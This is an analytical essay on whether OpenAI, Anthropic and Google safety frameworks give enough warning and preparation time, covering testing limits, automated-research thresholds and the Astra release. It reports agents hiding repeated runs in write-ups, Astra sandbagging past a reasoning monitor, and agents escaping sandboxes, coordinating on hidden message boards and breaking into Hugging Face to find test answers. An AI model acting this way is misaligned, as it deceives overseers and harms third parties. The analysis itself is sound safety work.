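The condition also depends on E, the amount by which tests understate a model's abilities. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, almost 30 points more than with the standard one. A test measures what a model does under particular conditions, and someone else may find conditions under which it performs better.

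*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a 2025 paper by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues that several frameworks treat a test result as the most a model can do, when it is really the least. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligent AI, published the paper, although the three were writing for themselves. They add the missing words to the companies' own sentences. Where Google describes what it will do with models "reaching" a critical level, for instance, they write "assessed as reaching". The difference matters because Google's procedure can do nothing about a model that has reached the level without anyone noticing.

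The critics also worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, perhaps because it recognises that it is being tested and that a high score would lead to restrictions. Ordinary testing errors might stay about the same size as models improve, but the error from sandbagging could grow with the model's ability. Collman and colleagues point out that tests would then be least reliable after a dramatic leap in ability, when developers need them most. They add that developers may have only a short time, or none, to detect a dangerous ability before a model learns to hide it.

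Developers have addressed some of these criticisms. The critics reviewed OpenAI's 2023 framework, and the 2025 version explicitly treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound. OpenAI also lists sandbagging, in which a model holds back during testing, as an area for research. If this happens, the company says it will find a testing method that overcomes the problem or use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored. The second option is sensible, but it requires someone to notice that the model was holding back and estimate by how much.

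Under its 2024 and 2025 policies, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. This rule works well when test results are unclear, but it helps much less when a test gives a clear result that is wrong. Anthropic doesn't claim to have solved that problem, and warns in its April 2026 policy that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

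The deepest disagreement is about numerical estimates. Collman and colleagues want each developer to estimate the chance that its tests will miss a dangerous ability, and the total risk that remains after all its safeguards. They say that NASA and other organisations with hard technical problems publish such estimates, and that a guess is better than nothing because people can criticise and improve it. Anthropic's sixfold buffer was a number of this general kind, but the company failed to design all of its tests to check it. Publishing a figure is therefore not enough, and developers also need to build tests around it. Still, a developer with no estimate of E has little basis for believing that its buffer is wide enough.

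In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025), of Apollo Research, argues that AI progress was already outpacing the frameworks and that their thresholds were too loosely defined. He suggests that standards bodies draw up a common list of "precursory capabilities", the components that a model needs before it can do something dangerous, and that developers test for these.

Anthropic had already tried a version of this for automated research. Its 2025 policy treated a model as safely below the thresholds if it could not yet handle a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Such a checkpoint gives an earlier warning and is easier to measure than the danger itself. But once a model passes it, the developer still faces the harder question of how far the model is from the thresholds.

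OpenAI has suggested adding a much more general measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits that none of them would exceed without showing that they had adequate safeguards. They would use perplexity alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a limit.

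Perplexity would make G easier to forecast, because work that Shah and colleagues cite found that errors in predicting text fall very smoothly as training grows. But no one has shown which level of perplexity corresponds to the ability to break into a power grid, and OpenAI has left the exact threshold open. Direct tests of dangerous abilities measure something close to the danger, though they are slower and messier. OpenAI, for example, needed further evidence to confirm that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

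## The assumption that automated research is the turning point

How long a safety buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress, and all three developers single out the automation of AI research by AI as an event that could change that pace. Each model could then speed up the arrival of the next, and Anthropic warns that all the other threats in its table could "develop very quickly".

The developers reserve some of their strictest measures for automated research. Google grades the security of model weights on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. Google recommends level 2+ security for models that reach its Critical levels in weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI research, and level 4 for models that can fully automate it. Anthropic recommends controls on a company's own chief executive only for automated research.

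### Where each developer sets the alarm

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its effect is the same as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research, if it meets either of two indicators. The "leading indicator" is an agent that is better at research than human scientists. The "lagging indicator" is a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that speed sustained for several months.

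There are also two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold. The first is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for the pace of AI progress to double. The doubling counts only if automation, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, is plausibly a substantial cause, and if the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

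Google has separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches "acceleration level 1" if Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has accelerated "substantially" from historical rates. It reaches "automation level 1" if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. An AI that could replace a whole research staff at three times the cost would meet Anthropic's threshold but not Google's automation level 1.

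### How far apart the alarms are

In Anthropic's illustrative baseline, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so progress at s times the normal speed would multiply it by 9^s a year.

| Speed | Growth in a year | Growth in a month | Yearly gain needed from algorithms if computing power still triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9× | 1.2× | 3× |
| Twofold (Anthropic) | 81× | 1.4× | 27× |
| Fivefold (OpenAI's Critical) | about 59,000× | 2.5× | about 20,000× |

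The last column shows how much AI would have to contribute. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as before to double overall progress, and nine times as fast to make it five times faster. The table leaves out Google because its term "substantially" could mean almost any speed.

The table makes the companies look more comparable than they are. Anthropic measures the overall abilities of AI, while OpenAI measures the calendar time between generations of models and decides for itself what counts as a generation. OpenAI's High threshold instead measures how much help researchers get. Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress.

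The baselines also differ. OpenAI uses 2024, Anthropic uses progress without significant help from AI, and Google uses unspecified "historical rates". The choice matters because Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index of abilities began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, arrived. A developer that used the two years before the change as its baseline would have seen the rate of progress nearly double, probably for reasons that had little to do with automated research.

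### Anthropic's revisions of 2026

In its April policy, Anthropic compared progress only with the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI, and the trend had to be one that "could lead" to greater acceleration. In July it added a second comparison, requiring progress to also be twice as fast as the fastest pace it has observed over at least three generations of models without significant contributions from AI. It also changed "could lead" to "seems likely to lead". Both changes make the threshold harder to reach. A model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must then get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on that model.

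Anthropic explained that, under the July revision, it would not treat the threshold as crossed if AI greatly sped up progress but other sources of progress slowed so much that the overall pace stayed level or fell.

Suppose, starting from the same ninefold baseline, that AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, so algorithms become nine times as efficient in a year instead of three times. In the same year, a chip shortage stops computing power from growing. Effective compute still grows ninefold. Without AI it would have grown only threefold, and since two years of threefold growth make ninefold growth, AI has doubled the rate of progress. That would satisfy the April comparison. The July version also requires twice the fastest earlier pace, which here means 81-fold growth, so ninefold growth falls far short of the threshold.

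Anthropic's reason is that the slowdown might continue to cancel out the help from AI, keeping progress at its present rate, and it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. But this assumes that the slowdown will last and that AI's contribution won't outgrow it. The slowdown may well be permanent if good ideas are becoming harder to find, whereas a shortage of chips can end. Suppose AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress while computing power is still flat. Effective compute would then grow 27-fold a year, or one and a half times the old pace. Once computing power started tripling again, growth would jump to 81-fold, twice the old pace, and meet the speed test, although the models would be no better at research than before. The developer would have been below its own threshold throughout the shortage, when it had the most time to prepare.

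Anthropic concedes that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that require less demanding safeguards, but it had not done so by July.

### The argument behind the thresholds

The case for putting the alarm here has four premises:

1. AI systems can take over most or all of the research that improves AI.
2. If they do, progress will become much faster.
3. People will then be unable to find and control new dangers as quickly as they appear.
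4. Developers will notice the change early enough to respond.

The first three are reasons to worry about automated research. Using it as a threshold assumes the fourth, because a warning that comes too late is of little use.

### Can AI do the research?

The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, which reported how well the company's coding agents were doing on real research work. Working without human intervention, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing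 code to run finished models.

These estimates come from everyday work, which makes them more realistic than a benchmark but harder to interpret. OpenAI's earlier post *Research acceleration* (2026) described the method in September. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at what researchers asked of them, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. It left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Because researchers choose which tasks to delegate, the success rate will understate progress if they hand over harder work as agents improve, and overstate it if they learn to avoid what agents do badly. OpenAI saw researchers delegating longer and more complex tasks, but agents still did very little high-level planning.

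Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data of this kind to argue against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. By his calculation, extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that the best models in September could do tasks of about 27 hours with 80% reliability. He puts the equivalent figure 133 times lower in OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times lower in Google's (about 9 minutes). Some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses, and 80% is a demanding standard. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of how much research AI can take over.

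It isn't clear whether OpenAI's models have reached its High threshold. In September the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It did not explain how an intern compares with the mid-career engineer in its framework. There seems to be no public self-improvement rating for its GPT-6 models, though OpenAI has declared one of them, Astra, Critical in cybersecurity. By mid-August its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, so researchers had plenty of assistance, but it is harder to judge whether that assistance was as good as a mid-career engineer's.

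A High rating would change little in practice. The only safeguard it requires is a High standard of security, which a model already needs if it is High in biology or cybersecurity. But outsiders would learn from the rating how close OpenAI thinks it is to Critical, the level at which the rule about halting development applies.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which agents had to make a discovery by themselves. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The agents had to invent a technique for improving a model after its main training, run the experiments and write up the results. Epoch AI compared their techniques with a recent human invention that neither agent had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after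 an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had apparently learned about the human method in training but still couldn't fully match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

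This is decent evidence that AI could not fully automate research in autumn 2026, but it comes from only one task. The task was also hard, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had already succeeded. Many human teams with the same budget would probably have failed too. Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

### From automated work to faster progress

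Automating part of AI research speeds up only that part. Suppose human work takes up half the time between two generations of models, and training runs and experiments take up the other half. If AI did all the human work instantly, progress would only double. Reaching OpenAI's fivefold speed would require cutting the total time by four-fifths. OpenAI accepts the general point and expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks. It also says computing power may limit research more as other constraints ease. The time spent on training runs and experiments isn't entirely fixed, though, because better researchers, human or AI, can get more out of each experiment.

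Slow adoption is a weaker objection. People who regard AI as a normal technology expect most organisations to take a long time to absorb it, but the organisations that matter here are the ones that build it. At OpenAI, adoption was uneven but not slow. The median researcher there made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users, the top tenth, were each using more than $7,000 worth.

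METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) estimated how much a newer model speeds up work on a single task. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The task had a clear score to improve, which suits AI, but many research problems have no such score.

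The closest thing to a measurement of overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They drew on an index of test scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When they included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

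*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That counts against the objection that computing power will limit progress, at least for now. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this assessment on trust.

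### Whether oversight can keep up

Each developer defends the third premise in a few sentences. OpenAI fears that new risks could appear faster than its current oversight could identify them. Google expects that anyone with enough computing power and a model that fully automates research could soon reach abilities far beyond Google's other thresholds. Both fears are reasonable, since laboratory studies and outside reviews take calendar time. If progress were five times as fast, effective compute would grow 2.5-fold during one month of testing.

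AI could also speed up oversight. OpenAI hopes it will, since an automated researcher could also work on safety, but says it cannot assume that safety will keep pace. The inflated results in Epoch AI's test show one reason for doubt. A person can expose a useless training method by running it again, but a useless safeguard may look good until someone attacks it. Anthropic recommends that once a model crosses its threshold, developers consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety.

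Slowing down is also difficult because a developer can restrict its most dangerous model without slowing its research much. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power it used for experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Its researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

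### Whether anyone will notice in time

OpenAI tracks self-improvement partly because it could bring a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration" in abilities, which fits poorly with its rule that a tracked risk must be measurable. Its lagging indicator would also come very late. By the time OpenAI could confirm that fivefold speed had lasted three months, effective compute would have risen about 16-fold, well beyond the sixfold buffer that Anthropic once kept. OpenAI would therefore have to rely largely on the leading indicator, but it doesn't define how it would recognise a superhuman researcher.

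Google comes closest to defending the fourth premise. It doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it can use its own progress as evidence. With other dangers, by contrast, outsiders may put more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google's testers do.

Events at Anthropic show how hard it can be for a company to measure its own progress. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, and had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate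 in the private version of the report was just below two, and the company said the 
factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

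By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Anthropic requires progress to be twice as fast as before and twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR's central figures fall short on both comparisons. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI has multiplied it by about 1.6. But Anthropic also counts a doubling that it only expects, and METR's range extends well above two, so Cotra's reading is fair.

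Measurement may not get easier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR could only narrow the speed-up to between 1.3 and 3, a range that includes Anthropic's threshold of 2.

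## The assumption that there will be time to prepare

None of the three frameworks gives a date by which models will reach its thresholds. But a developer that finds a dangerous ability has to build protections against it, which can take weeks to years. The developers therefore assume they will have enough time, either because the ability will arrive slowly enough or because they can stop and wait.

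### Schedules implied by the rules

The closest thing to a timetable in the frameworks is a schedule of reviews. Google plans to review its framework every year, and Anthropic plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. OpenAI promised in April 2025 to review its framework "at least once a year", though a review doesn't have to change anything. Yearly reviews are frequent enough only if models don't advance beyond what the rules cover within a year. At the illustrative pace in Anthropic's policy, effective compute grows ninefold in a year.

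Google stated this assumption explicitly in May 2024, when it published its first framework. It aimed to implement the framework by early 2025, which it expected to be well before the risks materialised.

Other clauses set an order of events. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained its first ASL-3 model, so that each level's tests would be ready before anyone needed them. It later dropped the promise, and its current policy has no next level to define.

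OpenAI's framework has several clauses of this kind. The company will start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. It requires extra protection during development both for models that have reached Critical and for those it forecasts will. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. These clauses work only if someone at OpenAI looks ahead. The 2023 version of the framework listed forecasting among its purposes, but the current version doesn't specify how far ahead to look.

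OpenAI says that by the time a model reaches the High level for self-improvement, the company will need to have made "significant progress" on the safety and security investments required for Critical. It then has until a model reaches Critical to finish them. In cybersecurity, models took about six months to get from one level to the other. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, and by 7 August it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical.

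OpenAI rates Astra below High for self-improvement in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company tested the model on 41 real bugs from its own research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, short of the score that would suggest a High rating. Nobody knows how long it will take models to get from High to the level above it.

### The dates the companies give elsewhere

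The same companies are much more willing to give dates outside their frameworks. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says it met its previous goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat 2030 as a plausible date for artificial general intelligence.

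These statements differ in kind. OpenAI's date is a goal, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned when announcing it that the company might fail completely. Still, a company that spends heavily to reach a goal should prepare for success. An automated researcher would probably meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, which would trigger its promise to halt. If OpenAI wants to meet its goal without halting, it has until March 2028 to specify protections for that level. This deadline follows from two of OpenAI's public statements, but it isn't in the framework.

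OpenAI has also made at least one short-term forecast that worked well. On 10 December 2025, it warned that its upcoming models were likely to pose a High cybersecurity risk, as Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported. Scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. About two months later, it treated a new model as having reached that level.

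This is roughly how preparation is supposed to work. The staff saw a trend, assumed it would continue and began work before a model had reached the High threshold. But they also knew what to prepare, because the framework already described the safeguards and security needed for a High model, though not for a Critical one.

### Why the dates stay out of the frameworks

There is a good case for leaving dates out, because a rule tied to an ability adjusts to the pace of progress, and a date can be badly wrong in either direction. In August 2025, when its best model scored 27%, OpenAI could easily have scheduled its cyber safeguards too late. If it had scheduled them too early, it would have paid for protections against models that didn't exist and might have found it harder to get the next warning taken seriously. Including dates would also put off some of the people who can agree on an if-then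 commitment.

OpenAI's framework also has a substitute for a forecast. It promises to halt development if protections are late, so in principle the company always has enough time. But the halt comes only after someone notices or suspects the ability. By then the model exists, thieves can try to steal it, and it may already have done something harmful during testing. The company also has to be willing to stop, and a developer that doesn't expect to stop needs a forecast more. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

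Developers could still include lead times in their frameworks. OpenAI can't know when a model will be able to design a new pathogen, but its engineers can estimate how long it would take to build the protections such a model would need. If they need a year, they should start when the ability might be a year away. A developer could publish that estimate without predicting when the ability will arrive, and outsiders could then check whether it had started in time. OpenAI's phrase "appears likely to cross" rightly refers to a future crossing, but it gives no time frame, so the crossing could be a week or two years away.

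### Astra: what happened

For the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard. Astra was the first model to put that sentence to the test:

- On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.
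- On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, was on hold.
- On 28 August, it restarted its large run.
- On 1 September, OpenAI declared both that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.
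- On 3 September, it released the model, with OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) setting out the main safety findings.

OpenAI paused training for two weeks after a separate incident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, and Astra was not involved. The company used the time to strengthen its training environments and extend its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the pause alongside the finding about Astra and the framework's promise to stop, so a reader could easily conclude that the framework had caused it.

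The two stories overlap. The pause covered some of Astra's training, and OpenAI held back larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer while it set higher standards for them. The company also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It is therefore hard to tell how much OpenAI would have slowed down after the test results alone, or after the incident alone.

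### Did OpenAI halt?

OpenAI slowed the development of Astra but didn't stop it. Some training and evaluation already met the new requirements and continued. Other work resumed as staff moved it into more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment research. On a strict reading of the framework, all further development should have stopped until the company had specified a Critical standard.

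OpenAI could reply that the rule applies to a model that has reached Critical, and that it only made that finding on 1 September, when the safeguards were already in place and there was no reason to halt. This is a fair reading of the table, but it makes the rule very weak, because a company could always avoid a halt by delaying the formal finding until its safeguards were ready.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI delayed the finding for this reason. It went public the day after it began to suspect Critical abilities, then spent the next few weeks gathering evidence that took time to produce. In one assessment, company experts supervised Astra while it attacked a widely used web browser, but gave it no ideas or directions. The model took 29 hours to break into a version that lacked some of the usual protections and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. The outside firm Irregular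 also found serious flaws with Astra's help, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A careful company might well take three weeks to reach a decision on such mixed evidence.

It would be better to require the halt on suspicion alone, much as Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 policies put the burden of proof on the company. OpenAI's framework already requires additional safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but it doesn't clearly require a halt for them.

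### Two readings of the episode

Astra can be seen as a success for the framework. OpenAI found that its most valuable unreleased product might be dangerous, said so publicly before it was sure, and paused parts of the work. Fortune described this as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety. Axios said it might be the first time any leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

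OpenAI's protections were also substantial. It encrypted Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training. It cut risky work off from the internet and required new models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them. When it released Astra, it limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI might have done all this without a framework, but the threshold gave staff an agreed point at which to act and gave the public a promise to compare with the company's actions.

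The less flattering reading is that OpenAI settled on a standard only after the danger had arrived. AI Lab Watch noted in April 2025 that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities, almost 16 months before the company suspected that it had a Critical model. The High rating in February was another obvious occasion to do so. When OpenAI had to decide what would be good enough, it took 25 days, so the job does not seem to have been too large to do earlier.

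Waiting did help in one way, because OpenAI knew much more by August. Many of its new controls drew on what had gone wrong at Hugging Face, and a standard from 2025 would probably have missed some of those weaknesses. But OpenAI could have written an imperfect standard and then improved it. Setting a standard early lets people decide how much protection is enough before they have a finished model and a launch to think about, and OpenAI had both in August.

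On balance, OpenAI acted fairly cautiously, but its framework did not give it the time it was supposed to. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but a model reached that level first. The protections were ready in time only because OpenAI could build most of them within a few weeks.

### Was there ever a Critical standard?

OpenAI does not seem to have published one by early December. Its announcement of 1 September came closest, with a section on the safeguards that critical abilities require. These safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra to attack hardened systems, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. These aims are sensible, but they set no standard for how robust or how quick the safeguards have to be. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 version of the Preparedness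 Framework.

Astra's system card contains far more detail. It summarises an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the protections were sufficient. OpenAI withheld parts of the report because they might help attackers, which is reasonable. But the framework also requires staff to set an "efficacy threshold", a required level of performance, for each safeguard, and the company has mostly published results without these thresholds. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to get round its training, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, and there are other safeguards in case the refusals fail. But an outsider still can't tell what refusal rate OpenAI required, or whether it required one at all.

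When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers. The same kind of monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". It found no sign that Astra does this unprompted, and most of its tests of ordinary behaviour showed improvement. Even so, a published standard would have had to specify whether a model can be released when its developer's monitors have this weakness.

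Outside testers were also short of time. The UK's AI Security Institute examined how easily Astra could evade monitoring, but could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent. It reported that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks that would defeat the safeguards without making the model much less capable, and found none that met the criteria.

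OpenAI has started preparing earlier in biology than it did in cybersecurity, where it had not published a standard by the time a model needed one. None of its four current biology tests puts Astra at the Critical level, but the company is already developing four detailed scenarios for a model at that level, has drawn up a list of possible safeguards and has held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists. It could still publish a biology standard before a model needs one.

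### How long strong security takes

Three weeks was enough for Astra partly because much of the work was in software. OpenAI could isolate networks, encrypt files and extend its monitoring without putting up buildings or designing chips. But it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

Protecting a model's weights from a determined government takes much longer. RAND's scale grades security by the attackers it should stop. Level 3 is meant to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 the standard operations of leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

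Anthropic's experience gives a rough idea of how long the less demanding security measures take. It described its ASL-3 security standard in September 2023 and put it into effect 20 months later, in May 2025. It presumably did not work on the standard for all of that time, and might have gone faster in an emergency. But the standard was meant mainly to stop criminals and other non-state groups, which is much easier than stopping a leading intelligence service.

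Lead times can be turned into safety buffers. If protections take L months to build, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, then a developer that starts work when the alarm sounds and doesn't slow down needs a buffer of

k = g^(L/12)

| Time needed to build protections | Buffer at 9× growth a year | Buffer at 81× growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| 6 months | 3× | 9× |
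| 12 months | 9× | 81× |
| 20 months | 39× | about 1,500× |

The sixfold buffer that Anthropic once kept would have left ample time for protections like those OpenAI built in August, but at either pace it would not have covered a year's work. No developer could run useful tests with a 1,500-fold buffer, because the tests would give warnings about models that were nowhere near dangerous. So for measures that take a long time to put in place, a developer has to begin long before its tests give any warning, or be prepared to stop for a long time when they do.

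AI may shorten the work. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and they could probably speed up software fixes greatly. They would help less with producing new hardware, constructing secure buildings or vetting staff. Attackers will have better models too. A criminal group with something like Astra might manage what only a state agency could do when RAND drew up its scale. If so, a company would need stronger protections just to stay at the same level on that scale.

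Google recommends level 4 security for models that can fully automate AI research. If its own models can do this by the time OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher, Google will have less than 16 months from early December 2026 to reach that level.

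## The assumption that risk arrives with release

The frameworks assume that one company trains one model, tests it, and then offers it to outsiders through a service the company controls. The weights never leave the company's computers, and if users try to do harm, the company can block them or withdraw the model. Under this assumption, misuse becomes a serious danger only when outsiders get access, and the frameworks place most of their protections against it at that point.

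### Where the rules put the checks

OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse of a model rated High in biology "before external deployment", and it has much the same rule for cybersecurity. Google says explicitly that it has to bring the risk of misuse down to an acceptable level "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". It recognises that its own staff could misuse a model, but it considers background checks, access restrictions and similar controls sufficient. It gives no argument for this beyond its "current assessment".

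According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers typically plan tests during training as well as before and after deployment. A company can therefore know that a model is dangerous some time before its safeguards against misuse are due.

Each developer also has some rules that don't wait for release:

| | What applies before release, or without one |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security for High models during development; safeguards against misalignment when the company makes large-scale internal use of a model that is High in cybersecurity; extra protection for Critical models throughout development |
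| Google | Security for the weights; for automated research and misalignment, a review of the remaining risk before "high-risk" internal use |
| Anthropic | Risk Reports that also deal with models in internal use |

AI Lab Watch welcomed OpenAI's rule on internal use in 2025, because the previous framework had only one sentence about misalignment, but noted that only a High rating in cybersecurity clearly triggers the rule. A model with a High rating for self-improvement would do its most worrying work inside the company, and OpenAI requires only security for that rating. Google's exception does not cover further development, including training. People can learn about a risk from Anthropic's reports, but the reports don't reduce it by themselves.

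The picture combines four presuppositions:

- Danger comes from users, who ask a model to help them do harm.
- A developer can learn what it needs to know by testing one model at a time.
- The developer keeps the weights, so it can always monitor users or cut them off.
- Release happens at a single moment, so one round of checks can guard it.

### The Hugging Face incident

The first assumption failed most visibly in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Agents running a research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

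The trouble began while OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning in May and June, often in exercises where agents were not supposed to use the internet or communicate with one another. The agents found ways to do both, and began leaving each other notes on an improvised message board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the test under way.

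In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff rebuilt it without knowing how the agents had been using it, and the company resumed its cyber tests. The agents soon had a new message board. From 10 July they worked their way into Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws.

Most of them already had the answer they needed. They had read that the test also checked how a contestant found the answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face in the hope of passing. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, and the effort did not raise their scores.

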